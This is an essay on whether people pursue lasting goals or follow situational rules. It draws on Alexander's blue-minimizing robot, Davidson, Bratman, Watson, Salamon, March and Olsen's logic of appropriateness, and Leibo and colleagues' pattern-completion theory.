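# Do Humans Have Goals or Only Rules for Situations? The Theories and the Tests

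## What the question asks

People explain what they do by what they want. A woman studies at night because she wants to become a doctor, and a man turns down a better-paid job because he wants to see his children grow up. *In Defence of Individual Rationality* (Borg, 2022) calls this the common-sense view, which holds that people mostly act on reasons they have. A rival view in psychology and sociology holds that people mostly do what people like them do in situations like theirs, and that talk of goals is a summary added by observers, including the person acting.

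Scott Alexander, then using the name Yvain, illustrated the rival view in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. He imagines a robot with a camera and a laser. Each moment the robot rolls forward a little, sweeps its camera across the scene and computes the average colour of the image. If the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser at wherever the blue appeared, and rolls on. Anyone who watched it for an afternoon would say its goal was to reduce the amount of blue in the world.

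If the robot enters a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram, it fires at the hologram, to no effect, and leaves the projector alone. It does the same on every later visit. If a lens over its camera turns yellow into blue, the robot shoots yellow things, and nothing in its program leads it to resist the lens or correct for it. Alexander then adds a side module with human-level intelligence, which can watch what the robot does but cannot read its program. The module learns exactly how a hologram projector works and may even be ashamed of the wasted shots, but the laser keeps firing at the hologram because the program contains only the instruction to find blue and shoot. Reducing blue was at most a goal of the robot's builders, and Alexander calls the robot itself "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

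The robot example shows only that an agent's behavior can look goal-directed, even to the agent itself, when no goal is guiding it. It doesn't show how much human behavior is like that. Unlike the robot, a person who understood projectors would presumably switch the projector off.

### The terms

A *goal* is a state of the world that a person tries to bring about by whatever means the circumstances allow. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, use the example of running the Boston marathon. Someone with that goal makes a training plan, eats well and turns up at the start on the right day. If she also wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps, she adds stretching to her routine. Abel and Ho think this ability of goals to combine with new knowledge is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour, and the blue robot lacks it. The psychologists Austin and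 Vancouver, whose definition appears in *The Role of Goals, Outcome Expectations, and Normative Beliefs*, count an inner representation of a desired state as a goal whether or not the person is aware of it.

Many goals are short-lived. *Continuous goal representations* gives the example of someone who leaves her desk to fetch a watering can for a plant, arrives in the kitchen and no longer knows why she came. A *lasting goal* guides what people do for years and across different situations, as when two parents want their daughter to grow up bilingual and choose nurseries, babysitters and summer holidays accordingly until she is eighteen. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, says that people show a strong attachment to goals they have chosen, and argues that this stubbornness saves mental effort, protects against distraction and keeps people going when no reward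 is near. But persistence alone does not prove that someone has a lasting goal, because a person who had only learned the rule "finish what you start" would persist too.

That maxim is a *situational rule*, a disposition of the form "in a situation of this kind, do this", without reference to what the act achieves. Lowering one's voice in a cinema is an example. People can acquire such rules through imitation, instruction, or trial and error. In one form of trial-and-error learning, a person stores how rewarding an act has been but not what it brought about. Dayan and Berridge describe the result as "direct rules for how to behave", which can become independent of any particular outcome.

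A *habit* is a situational rule that a person has learned by repeating a rewarded act in a stable setting. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) gives the example of fastening a seatbelt. The habit serves safety, and the driver may well have acquired it for that reason, but she need not think of safety, even unconsciously, each time she buckles it. The paper calls such a habit goal-aligned, as opposed to goal-dependent. Much of the later argument depends on this distinction, because an aligned habit and a real goal produce the same behavior on an ordinary day.

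Economists usually describe what people want with a *utility function*, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the person always chooses the available option with the highest expected number. Suppose a curry is worth 10 to someone, soup 4 and no dinner 0. She can have soup at home or go out to a curry house that is full half the time, in which case she gets no dinner. Going out has an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, which beats 4, so she goes. If we double all the numbers and add 3, the curry is worth 23, soup 11 and no dinner 3. Going out now scores 13 against 11, so she still goes. Abel and Ho stress, following a classical result of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, that only this kind of shifting and stretching leaves all preferences the same. Raising soup alone from 4 to 6, for example, would make her stay in. A utility function therefore describes a pattern of preferences,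 without assuming that the diner has the numbers in her head.

Finally, a *stated value* is something a person says matters to them, in a survey, an argument or a moral judgement. A man who tells an interviewer that keeping fit is important to him may be sincere and still not have fitness as a goal. *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity*, an expert statement for Australian exercise professionals, counts an outcome as a goal only if the person is committed to it, meaning willing to put feeling, thought and effort into it. Wanting or even intending the outcome is not enough.

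### Three questions that people run together

"Do humans have goals?" can be a question about causes. Does a representation of the outcome help cause the act, so that representing a different outcome, or having different beliefs about how to reach it, would have led to a different act? The blue robot's acts are not caused this way.

The question can also be whether describing someone in terms of goals helps an observer predict and summarise what they do. For the robot it does, as long as nobody projects a hologram in front of it. With enough freedom, an observer can fit a goal to any behaviour. If each act a person performs is assigned a utility of one and every alternative zero, the person maximises utility whatever she does. Alexander considers saving the robot's goal in a similar way, by adding exceptions for holograms and for its current visual system, but rejects this as overfitting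 a curve.

A goal description is informative only if it could fail to fit the behaviour. Abel and Ho recount a theorem, from earlier work by Abel and others, about reward functions, which assign a number to each experience and add the numbers up over time. If the number may depend only on the latest state, there are ways of dividing behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward function can express. For example, someone is content with two black socks or two brown ones but dislikes a mixed pair. If each sock is scored separately, with *a* for black and *b* for brown on the left foot, and *c* for black and *d* for brown on the right, the matching pairs score *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, and the mixed pairs *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. Both sets total *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the matching pairs cannot both score higher than both mixed pairs. Scoring whole pairs solves the problem. Whether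 goals describe a person well therefore depends partly on the language used to state them.

The remaining question is whether a person's goals, if she has any, are consistent enough for a single utility function to represent them. A person might have real goals that conflict. The LessWrong post *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* raises the possibility that people fail to act as if they had a utility function because three valuation systems in the brain value things in conflicting ways. Such a person's choices would be inconsistent even though goals caused some of her behaviour. Conversely, someone well trained in following rules could make consistent choices without having goals.

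Writers on this topic often shift from one question to another. Borg describes critics of common sense who start from a demanding standard, on which a rational person maximises utility, considers all the evidence and reasons by logic and probability theory. They show that people fall short of this standard and conclude that people often do not act on their reasons. One of Borg's replies is that deciding by a rough shortcut does not make someone irrational. This seems right as far as it goes. Failing to maximise utility is evidence about how consistent people are, and it takes a further argument to draw a conclusion about what causes their actions.

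### Why ordinary days cannot decide

Two people drive to the same office. One has the goal of reaching work, and the other has the rule "turn left at the bridge" and similar rules for the rest of the route. Both turn left every morning. If the goal and the rule make a left turn equally likely, watching a driver turn left, even on two hundred mornings, does not help us tell which of the two that driver has.

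When the bridge closes, the driver with the goal looks for another crossing, takes the train, or rings the office and works from home, while the driver with the rule turns left and meets a barrier. This is a test only if both drivers know about the closure beforehand, because even a driver with a clear goal will turn left if nobody has told her. A realistic rule-follower also has more than one rule. A closed bridge is only mildly unfamiliar to an adult who has met roadworks before, so she has probably learned to follow diversion signs and to ring in when she is going to be late.

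Real cases tend to mix habit and goal pursuit. Wood and colleagues discuss a professor who heads for the doorway he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation, then notices his mistake and walks round to an open one. They read the first half as habit and the second half as goal pursuit. The example comes from the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska, who hold that all human action is goal-driven. That would mean a leftover goal of using the old door briefly overrode the goal of using the new one. Wood and colleagues object that nobody can test this, because a defender can always propose another goal when one is ruled out.

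The rival view can also be stretched to fit any behaviour. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) model people on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In their theory, people act by completing patterns, as if answering the question "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" (James March and Johan Olsen's "logic of appropriateness"). They accept that incentives affect behaviour, but claim that their theory can explain everything that reward or utility explains, and more simply. If it could, no closed bridge would count as evidence against it either. Each side therefore has to say in advance which goals or rules it means.

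The difficulty grows with the scale of the behavior. *Social agency*, an essay written in 2023 and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, describes a pupil near the end of high school who starts looking at colleges and seems to be planning for her long-term future. According to the essay, she is doing what is normal for her age, and all human planning consists of patterns that people copy from each other. On this account, the patterns look purposeful because successful ones brought status and people copied them. The evidence is mostly introspection, and the writer admits to barely knowing the relevant fields. Still, the explanation is a problem for the view that people have goals, because if culture has already sorted the rules by how well they work, following them will look like pursuing goals as long as life stays roughly the same.

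### What each view predicts

The views should therefore lead to different predictions in *unfamiliar circumstances*, meaning conditions unlike those in which a person's dispositions formed. If lasting goals guide people, they should change their methods but keep their aims. If people follow situational rules, they should keep acting as before or copy those around them. Moral judgement faces unfamiliar circumstances when the questions are far from daily life, such as those about people ten thousand years from now or creatures unlike any we know. Someone who cares about an outcome such as less suffering can start from that goal, and her answer should stay the same when the question is reworded. Someone with only rules has to borrow one from the nearest familiar case, so her answer should depend on which case the wording brings to mind. If people have stable goals, the values they state should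 also agree across settings and match what they do. On the rule view, stated values should agree within a setting but shift between settings. Leibo and colleagues expect even tastes to form through experience and culture, rather than come from a fixed list of preferences.

| | If lasting goals guide people | If situational rules guide people | What can blur the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar circumstances | New means, same aim | The old act continues, or the person copies others | The person has not heard of the change, or already has a rule for such changes |
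| Moral questions far from daily life | Answers follow from the outcomes the person cares about and survive rewording | Answers follow the nearest familiar case and shift with the wording | A person with clear goals may lack the facts to apply them |
| Consistency of stated values | Agreement across settings and with conduct | Agreement within a setting, drift between settings | Real goals can conflict, and "do not contradict yourself" is itself a rule |

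### What ethics has at stake

Several moral theories are based on people's values. Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, and preference utilitarians want to satisfy as many of everyone's preferences as possible. Other philosophers distrust people's actual wants and rely instead on extrapolated ones, which people would have if they knew more and thought more clearly. All these theories assume that people have wants to satisfy or extrapolate. A theory that counts only pleasure and pain depends less on that assumption.

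If people have only rules for situations, the method most undermined is extrapolation, which means doing what someone would want if she knew more. Knowing more changes what someone does only where her actions depend on her beliefs about their results. Alexander's robot learns everything about projectors and still shoots at the hologram, so extrapolating from it means either repeating its old behaviour or supplying a goal of our own. In the discussion under *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai added that even a real goal might not be enough. A robot could want fewer blue cells but picture the world as a flat grid of coloured squares. The world contains no such squares, so it is hard to say what would satisfy the robot. A person who wants to please her ancestors' spirits may be in a similar position.

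Another commenter answered that humans, unlike robots, can reflect, so we can ask them what they want, and they may reply that they would defer to a wiser version of themselves. A third commenter then imagined a robot that gives the same kind of thoughtful reply and goes straight back to shooting at blue. This seems the hardest point for anyone who hopes to build an ethics on people's considered values, because a thoughtful answer about what someone values may itself come from a situational rule for such conversations. To find out whether it is anything more, we have to look at what the person does afterwards.

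## Theories on which people pursue lasting goals

Ruth is eighteen, wants to be a doctor, and has just failed the entrance exam for medical school. If lasting goals guide people, she should change what she does next while still aiming to become a doctor, at least for a while. A theory that supports this prediction has to explain how wanting something can cause a person to act, and how a decision Ruth makes at eighteen can still guide what she does at twenty-five.

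### Acting for a reason

Ruth paid a registration fee before the exam. If someone asked her why, she would say that she wants to study medicine and cannot get in without the exam. Donald Davidson analysed answers of this kind in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the 1963 paper that opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On his analysis, Ruth has a "pro attitude" towards acts that bring her closer to medical school, and she believes that paying the fee is such an act. Davidson calls the pair her primary reason and holds that it caused her to pay.

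The claim about causes was controversial. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers at the time thought that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not name a cause of the kneeling. They thought a reason explains an act by showing its point. Davidson replied that a person can have a reason for an act and perform it, but not for that reason. Suppose Ruth's father is a surgeon and she would like to please him. Wanting to be a doctor and wanting to please her father both make the payment look sensible. If only one of them led her to pay, something must distinguish it from the other, and Davidson saw no good candidate except causation.

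Some critics objected that a want is a standing condition, while a cause has to be an event. Davidson pointed out that we say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect, which is also a standing condition. There is usually a triggering event too. For example, a driver who wants to get home safely notices his turn coming up and signals. Ruth's wish to be a doctor can work in the same way. It has no effect on her behaviour for weeks, until a letter about a deadline arrives and she fills in a form that evening.

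Explanations by wants might also be empty. If "Ruth wants to be a doctor" only meant "Ruth does whatever she thinks will make her a doctor", it would explain her conduct as little as "sugar is soluble" explains why sugar dissolves. Davidson answers that desires have other signs, including feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, but she also finds the thought of tea pleasant, dislikes being without it, and keeps thinking about it. If Ruth fails an exam, spends July miserable and still reads about surgery on the bus, her misery and her reading are some evidence of her desire apart from her steps towards a degree. The evidence is weak, since failing an exam is embarrassing whatever one wants.

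Davidson thought a reason can explain an act without a law about what people with such reasons do. Someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it, even without knowing which rocks break which windows. Likewise, if one would-be doctor resits the exam and another gives up, wanting to be a doctor can still have been a cause of what each did before. The theory therefore predicts little on its own. Asking people which of their wants led them to act may not settle the matter, because Davidson accepts that they can be wrong about their reasons. For example, a man who believes he is poisoning Charles to spare him pain may really be doing it to get him out of the way.

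Davidson's analysis leaves a larger gap for anyone who wants to defend lasting goals. He counts social conventions among the possible pro attitudes, along with passing fancies such as a sudden desire to touch someone's elbow. A man who lowers his voice in a cinema because that is the convention has a primary reason too. The analysis would fit Ruth equally well if she had applied only because the best pupils at her school always apply for medicine. Davidson shows how a goal could cause an act, but a rule that someone accepts could cause an act in the same way, and his analysis doesn't require either to last.

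### How a decision can last for years

People can want incompatible things. Ruth may want to start studying medicine in October and also want to spend October in Peru, but she cannot sensibly *intend* both. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) focuses on intentions of this kind and treats them as parts of plans, most of which are incomplete.

People need plans because thinking takes time. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) presents a design for a rational agent that has limited capacity for reasoning and uses plans. If Ruth reconsidered her career every Monday, she would do so about three hundred times in six years, and she might well choose differently on a bad Monday.

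Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) describes a plan as settling a question about the future. The planner still has to find the means, but the plan limits which ones she can use. Once Ruth intends to study medicine, she stops asking whether to and starts asking how to get in. She also rules out a summer job that overlaps with the exam, however well it pays. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a later collection of Bratman's essays, adds that a planner needs a special reason to give up a plan, and that plans usually start out sketchy and get filled in when the time comes. Ruth can decide at eighteen to study medicine and wait years to choose between being a surgeon and a family doctor.

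Because of her exam result, Ruth can't start in October as planned. She still intends to become a doctor, so she needs to find another way to do it. According to Metapsychology's review of the same collection, if I intend to do one thing and know that another is necessary for it, I must intend the other as well. If Ruth knows that she can't qualify without passing some entrance exam, she must intend to pass one or stop intending to be a doctor. She can decide later which exam to take and when, as long as she decides by the last date for registering.

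Whether failing gives her a special reason to drop the plan depends on how badly and how often she fails. Missing the mark by two points hardly gives her one. If she comes in the bottom tenth three years running, the plan no longer fits what she has learned about her chances, and giving it up would be reasonable. So on Bratman's theory someone can abandon a lasting goal, but if she plans rationally, she won't abandon it merely because she is in a different mood this week.

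This also helps answer the objection that persistence may come from a maxim such as "finish what you start". The maxim might keep Ruth studying until June, but by July the exam is over and there is nothing left to finish. If she had only the maxim, she would have no basis for choosing between a resit and a biology degree, whereas if she intends to become a doctor, she can compare them by how likely each is to make her one.

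Still, these requirements are standards for a rational planner. Bratman asks why they count as norms of rationality, and whether a planner who reflected on them would keep accepting them. The Metapsychology reviewer doubts that there is a problem and sees no reason why the practical benefits of consistency would not justify it. But justifying these requirements would not show how often real eighteen-year-olds plan this way.

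### One goal, many means

Ruth has several options in July. She can resit next summer, take a biology degree and apply as a graduate, or try a foreign medical school that uses a different exam. *A theory of goal-systems* (Kruglanski, Shah and colleagues, 2002) applies cognitive psychology to motivation and describes goals and means as ideas that people connect in their minds. Most goals have more than one means. The theory calls all the means to one goal the *equifinality set*, a term Etkin (2023) also uses in *Variety among Means*. When one means becomes unavailable, another in the set can replace it.

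Resitting an exam, dissecting frogs and filling in forms in Hungarian have little in common except that each might make Ruth a doctor. If she turns from one to another as her options close, a single goal explains the whole sequence, while a rule-based account needs a separate rule for each step. But people can have rules for common setbacks, such as closed roads and failed applications, and Ruth's school may have a standard talk in which a teacher recommends exactly these three options. The argument for a goal is stronger if she finds a route that nobody suggested to her.

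Goal systems theory also explains why people do dull work. In *Modes of self-regulation*, Kruglanski, Orehek and colleagues describe someone who considers various paths after high school, chooses a bachelor's degree, and so sits through boring lectures and reads dry textbooks. They distinguish assessing which goals and means are worthwhile from starting to pursue the goal. Someone can be good at one and bad at the other. Ruth, for example, might carefully compare medical schools in a spreadsheet but never apply.

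People also have several goals at once. *The quest for multifinality in goal pursuit* proposes that they look for "multifinal" means, which serve more than one of their goals. Suppose Ruth wants to be a doctor, earn some money and stay near her boyfriend. Working as a hospital porter while she prepares for the resit serves all three goals, and the Hungarian medical school serves only one. If her boyfriend leaves her in September, Hungary may start to look attractive. She would seem to an observer to keep changing her mind, although she still wants to be a doctor. The theory predicts that people's preferences among means should shift with whatever other goals are active.

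However, we have to name the goal in advance and as specifically as Ruth did in her own planning, where it was medicine. Otherwise, if she became a nurse, a defender of lasting goals could say that she had really wanted to help the sick all along.

### What someone values and what moves her

Suppose that three weeks after the results Ruth has not opened a book. She gets up at noon and plays computer games, but when her aunt asks, she says she still wants to spend her life in medicine. She may be lying, or she may have lost the goal without noticing. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) allows a third possibility, that she values medicine but something else motivates her.

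Watson holds that to value something is to think it good, and that people can want things they don't think good. His examples are a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any good in the act. More often, people see some good in what they want, but want it more strongly than they think it merits. Ruth, for example, can think that games are a decent way to spend an hour and still play for nine hours.

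Watson then describes two systems. A person's *valuational system* consists of the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, lead her to judge what she should do, all things considered. Her *motivational system* consists of whatever moves her to act. The two overlap a good deal, but rarely completely. Watson remarks that only God is a free agent without qualification, and that human beings are "only more or less free agents, typically less".

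On this view, Ruth's lasting goals may be those she endorses on reflection, even if she doesn't act on them in a bad month. Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, make up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He admits that crediting most people with coherent life plans is "something of a fiction", but he thinks everyone has some fairly long-term aims and some principles they are willing to defend.

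Watson also describes attitudes that closely resemble situational rules. A person can feel bad about moving away from her family, or recoil from divorce, purely because she grew up with these attitudes, and the aversion can remain when she no longer sees any justification for it. He does not count such attitudes as values, even when the person expresses them in moral language. This makes it hard to tell whether Ruth, the surgeon's daughter, values medicine. She does if she thinks about it calmly and finds it worth doing, but not if she merely feels guilty at the thought of anything else, and the two can look much the same from outside and perhaps to Ruth. Watson adds that a desire can affect what someone judges to be worthwhile for only as long as the desire lasts, so it also matters when we ask her.

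Another way to identify Ruth's real aims is by what she wants to want. She lies in bed and wishes she felt like studying. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that people identify with a desire by wanting it to be the one that moves them. Watson objected that a desire about desires is just one more desire. If Ruth wants to want to study, but also wants to be the sort of person who does not care about exams, we still need to know why one of these desires reflects her real aims and the other does not.

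A similar attitude appears in David Lewis's theory of value, set out in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989, reprinted 1999). Lewis holds that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. The conditions matter because what Ruth wishes she wanted at noon in a dark bedroom may differ from what she would wish she wanted after a year on a hospital ward. But the theory also makes value depend on people's dispositions, and Lewis concedes that it comes uncomfortably close to implying that other dispositions would have made other things valuable. If people's considered attitudes turned out to depend on the setting in which they formed them, his definition would need one setting to be the ideal one.

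Lewis and Watson both still link valuing to motivation. Lewis calls the connection conceptual. Watson says that if someone were never inclined to act on a supposed value when circumstances called for it, this would count against her having the value. So the distinction between valuing and wanting can explain how Ruth keeps her values through some weeks in bed, but not how she could keep them if she stayed there for the rest of her life.

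### Salamon's objection: people skip the obvious steps

Anna Salamon's *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010), a LessWrong post, starts with a silly example taken from another writer, in which an aspiring comedian whose only goal in life is to be the best comedian ever tries to improve by watching reruns of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*. Salamon thinks most people resemble him. They do not automatically ask what they are trying to achieve or how they would know if they had achieved it. They do not gather information about what has worked for others, test several methods, or concentrate on the best one. People go through long training programmes "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries, and people who type all day keep typing with two fingers.

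Salamon allows that people have goals in some limited senses. They tell stories about what they are aiming at, look for activities that fit the role they see themselves in, and sometimes feel glad or disappointed at the result. But she says they mostly act from habit or impulse, or remember the goal and do something that feels associated with it. Ruth might be an example in August. Once she is out of bed, she rereads last year's textbook with a new highlighter, but she never asks for a breakdown of her marks or thinks to ask her cousin, who passed, how he prepared.

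The obvious reply is that someone can have a goal and pursue it badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on instrumental rationality says that a person is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends, so someone who is bad at this must still have ends. Davidson's analysis supports the same reply, since it requires only that the agent *believe* the act will serve her goal. If the comedian sincerely thinks that Garfield will sharpen his timing, he is pursuing a goal, even though he is wrong about how to achieve it.

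Salamon's explanation fits this reply quite well. She argues that most courses of action are ineffective, just as most possible answers on a calculus test are wrong, so we need no special reason why an eight-year-old fails one. She also thinks that people are better at working out in words what would help than the systems that drive their behaviour are at responding. For example, someone can know that the glass floor of a tower is safe and still not want to step on it. (She gives no data for her estimate that about 5% of people could even understand the usefulness of her steps once someone points them out.) But as she notes, rocks also fail calculus tests, without trying to pass. Failure alone therefore doesn't distinguish someone who pursues a goal clumsily from someone who has no such goal.

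Some of her examples help the case for goals. She observes that people spend their Saturdays "enjoying themselves" without keeping track of which activities they enjoy, and that people who fear illness and car accidents take precautions without looking up the risks. Few of us would conclude that these people don't want to enjoy Saturday or stay alive. If people skip useful steps even toward these goals, then skipping steps toward becoming a doctor is weaker evidence that someone doesn't want to be one.

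Omitting a step is stronger evidence that someone lacks a goal when the step is easy and well known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone with the goal has a 60% chance of taking such a step, and someone without it has a 10% chance. Their chances of omitting it are then 40% and 90%. If Ruth omits five such steps, and the omissions are independent, the odds that she has the goal fall by a factor of (0.9 ÷ 0.4)⁵, or about 58. For an obscure step, the chances of taking it might be 12% and 10%, and five omissions would lower the odds by only about a tenth. Independence is a strong assumption, though. If a single fear of failing again keeps Ruth from all five easy steps, the omissions are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

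So on this reply, Ruth can still have the goal of becoming a doctor even if she misses any number of steps that she does not know about, many that she has not thought of, and some that she knows about but puts off. The reply fails when she knows that a step is necessary, could easily take it, has no better route in mind, and still lets one deadline after another pass. At that point she does not intend, in Bratman's sense, to become a doctor. If she is never even tempted to act, Watson would doubt that she values becoming one. If she feels a pang each time a deadline passes, she may still wish she were a doctor, but it is no longer her goal, because she is not trying.

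People who do plenty, but nothing that quite serves their stated goals, are harder to explain. In *Humans are not automatically strategic — "inner work" edition*, a May 2026 sequel to Salamon's post, chrislakin asks why someone who says they want to learn Chinese downloads the language app Duolingo, and why someone who says they want to get fit sticks to whatever is most fun and sociable. He guesses that they are optimising for other things. If so, these people do have goals, but not the ones they profess. Salamon's remark about roles suggests a less flattering possibility, that people download the app simply because that is what someone who is "learning Chinese" does.

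Ruth's behavior in August could fit any of these descriptions. She might be pursuing medicine badly, pursuing something else, such as her father's approval, or acting the part of a future doctor. Her reaction would help us tell which if her cousin brought her some old exam papers and told her that the highlighting is useless and the papers got him in. If she has been pursuing medicine badly, she should start on the papers. If she wants her father's approval, her reaction should depend heavily on whether he is likely to find out. If she is acting the part, we would expect her to thank her cousin, put the papers on the shelf, and go back to highlighting.

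## Theories on which people follow rules tied to situations

Ruth, a surgeon's daughter, is preparing to resit an exam. If she puts away her cousin's old exam papers and goes back to highlighting her textbook, anyone who thinks she has a lasting goal has to call it a lapse. On a theory of situational rules, her choice is normal, because where she comes from, people in her position spend August with a textbook. If they had all crammed from old papers, she would have done so too, and she would have looked much more like someone with a goal.

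### What does someone like me do here?

The organisation theorist James March and the political scientist Johan Olsen gave this idea its best-known form. Their paper *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders* (1998) contrasts two "logics" of action. Someone who follows a logic of consequences compares the likely results of each option and chooses the one that best serves their preferences. Someone who follows a logic of appropriateness matches the situation to an identity and does what that identity requires.

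Suppose Tom is deciding how much money to give at a colleague's wedding. If he follows the logic of consequences, he considers how giving £20, £50 or £100 would affect his bank balance and his standing at work, and picks the best option. If he follows the logic of appropriateness, he asks three questions, which Managing Research Library's *decision making as rule following* quotes from a 1994 book by March: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do in such a situation? Tom answers that this is a colleague's wedding, that he is a colleague and not a brother, and that colleagues give about £50, so he gives £50 without having to think about what it will achieve.

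The two logics also suggest different ways of changing what Tom does. March and Olsen say that under the first logic we influence people with incentives, and under the second we offer them another interpretation of themselves or their situation. To get Tom to give £100, we could promise to refund half of it, or we could remind him that he introduced the couple.

*The Logic of Appropriateness* (Organizations and Markets, 2007), a blog post, says the idea includes an element of will that older accounts of social roles sometimes lack. When Tom decides on a wedding gift, he has to choose whether to act as a colleague, an old friend of the bride or a father with an overdraft. A goal could influence that choice, since he may act as a father with an overdraft because he wants to keep his money. A goal could also be among his reasons for following the custom. *The logic of appropriateness* (Olsen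 and March, 2004) says that people follow rules because they see them as natural, rightful, expected and legitimate. If "expected" means that Tom fears what his colleagues will say about a smaller gift, he is still thinking about consequences.

March and Olsen accept that most actions involve some of each logic, and describe several ways the two might fit together. People may follow whichever logic is clearer, so that Tom relies on custom when he can't tell what a larger gift would get him, and calculates when the custom is vague. They may use one logic for the main decision and the other for the details. Calculation may also become a rule. Tom agonised over his first wedding present, but by the tenth he gives what he always gives, and a new colleague who asks him for advice learns the amount without the reasoning behind it.

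Finally, either logic may be a special case of the other. A believer in consequences can treat the £50 custom as a way to avoid calculating, while a believer in appropriateness can treat calculating as what certain people, such as investors, are supposed to do in certain situations. Goldmann (2005), in *Appropriateness and consequences*, complains that the logics overlap considerably and that it is hard to tell whether they are theories, perspectives or ideal types. If each can absorb the other, we can't tell from any wedding present which one Tom used.

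### Completing a pattern

Joel Leibo and his colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, think calculation is one kind of appropriate behavior. They set out their theory in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) and revised it in 2026. They start with adults who have already absorbed a culture and ask what those adults will do next, whereas economists usually start with individuals who have preferences and ask how a society arises from them.

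In their model, a person makes an observation *o*, which enters a "global workspace", a temporary store for whatever she has in mind. She then adds further items *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on up to *z*ₖ. Some are memories, which she retrieves because they resemble what is already in the workspace. Others come from a pattern-completing network *p*, which stands for everything she has absorbed from language and culture. The same network then supplies the action *a*:

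*a* ~ *p*( · | *o*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ)

*p* assigns a probability to each way the story in her workspace could continue, and her action is a random draw from those continuations. She then stores the whole episode in memory, where it serves as a precedent for later actions. The formula has no term for how good an outcome would be.

In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on the table. She recalls that she is hungry and likes apples, and the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also recalls that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. If she recalls that eating apples is forbidden, she is even less likely to eat the apple, and this memory will affect her behavior wherever she encounters apples. If there is a plate on the table instead of the banana, she doesn't need to recall that plates are inedible, because that is already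 part of *p*. If she first asks herself when her next meal is, and the answer is a feast in an hour, she may eat nothing.

Leibo and colleagues argue that "Alice likes apples" is itself the completion of a pattern, although it looks like an ordinary preference under another name. Alice has eaten apples before and belongs to groups with certain tastes, and from this she infers what kind of person she is. They say the same of someone who thinks of himself as a person who likes rock music. If he later turns to electronic music, a fixed utility function that an economist inferred from his earlier choices will no longer fit. The economist can let the listener's utility depend on what he has heard before, but would then have to explain how, which Leibo and colleagues want their theory to do.

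They think people often find out what they want in the same way, by coming up with a plausible reason for something they have just done. The most striking evidence comes from split-brain patients, in whom the two halves of the brain are disconnected. When the right half prompts an act, the left half, which controls speech, detects the act and immediately produces a confident but invented reason for it. This shows that a person can sincerely report a goal that had nothing to do with the act. It doesn't show how often people with intact brains do this.

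The theory must explain five facts about norms. First, norms depend on context. Tom may make a joke about his own family that would offend if he made it about a friend's. According to the theory, this is because the setting and the identities of those present are in the workspace and affect what comes next. Second, norms are often arbitrary, like wearing black at funerals, which the theory explains by saying that people reproduce whatever precedents they have. Third, norms mostly work automatically, even when people are distracted. On this theory, a familiar situation needs only a short completion, without a chain of reasoning. Fourth, norms can change fast. In an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, once a minority with a new convention passed roughly a quarter of the group, everyone adopted it. The theory's explanation is that each person who switches gives the others another precedent.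 Fifth, people maintain norms through approval and disapproval, from prison sentences down to frowns. Disapproval can teach a norm even when it doesn't punish the person who broke it. If I tell a friend that the prime minister has behaved disgracefully, my friend learns what prime ministers must not do.

The last of these facts does not test the theory, because Leibo and colleagues define a norm as behaviour supported by a convention of approval and disapproval, and they say that the fact follows from this definition. The theory does succeed on the other four, and experiments on habits also support it, as does the finding that character traits predict single acts only weakly. But a theory of rule-following ought to do well on facts about norms, and the bolder claim is that it also covers everything else.

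Part of that claim is that argument can change some of our rules but not others. Leibo and colleagues distinguish *explicit* norms, which people can put into words and recall, from *implicit* ones, such as how close to stand to someone, which repetition has built into *p*. Someone who feels obliged to send money to poor people far away may talk herself out of it by noting that richer people send nothing, but she can't talk herself out of her discomfort when a stranger stands too close. Leibo and colleagues hold that implicit norms guide most social behaviour and change through repetition, not reflection. If this is right, people who knew more and thought more clearly would still keep many of their present attitudes only because they had practised them.

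### Incentives without a utility function

People buy fewer apples when the price rises, and Leibo and colleagues explain this without assuming that buyers weigh costs against benefits, as they seem to. The new price enters Alice's workspace, and she has learned from countless examples what people like her do when prices rise. Their own example is a manager who has in mind that the goal is to maximise quarterly profits. Since *p* has learned from a great deal of business talk, it completes the thought with the kinds of things that raise profits. They describe the manager as "parroting" a pattern associated with achieving goals.

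These theories treat listing options, predicting their results and choosing the one with the highest expected value as another norm, one that prevails among economists and engineers. An economist whose paper violates the axioms of expected utility theory can expect a rejection, and a manager who decides without a cost-benefit analysis may have to justify the decision.

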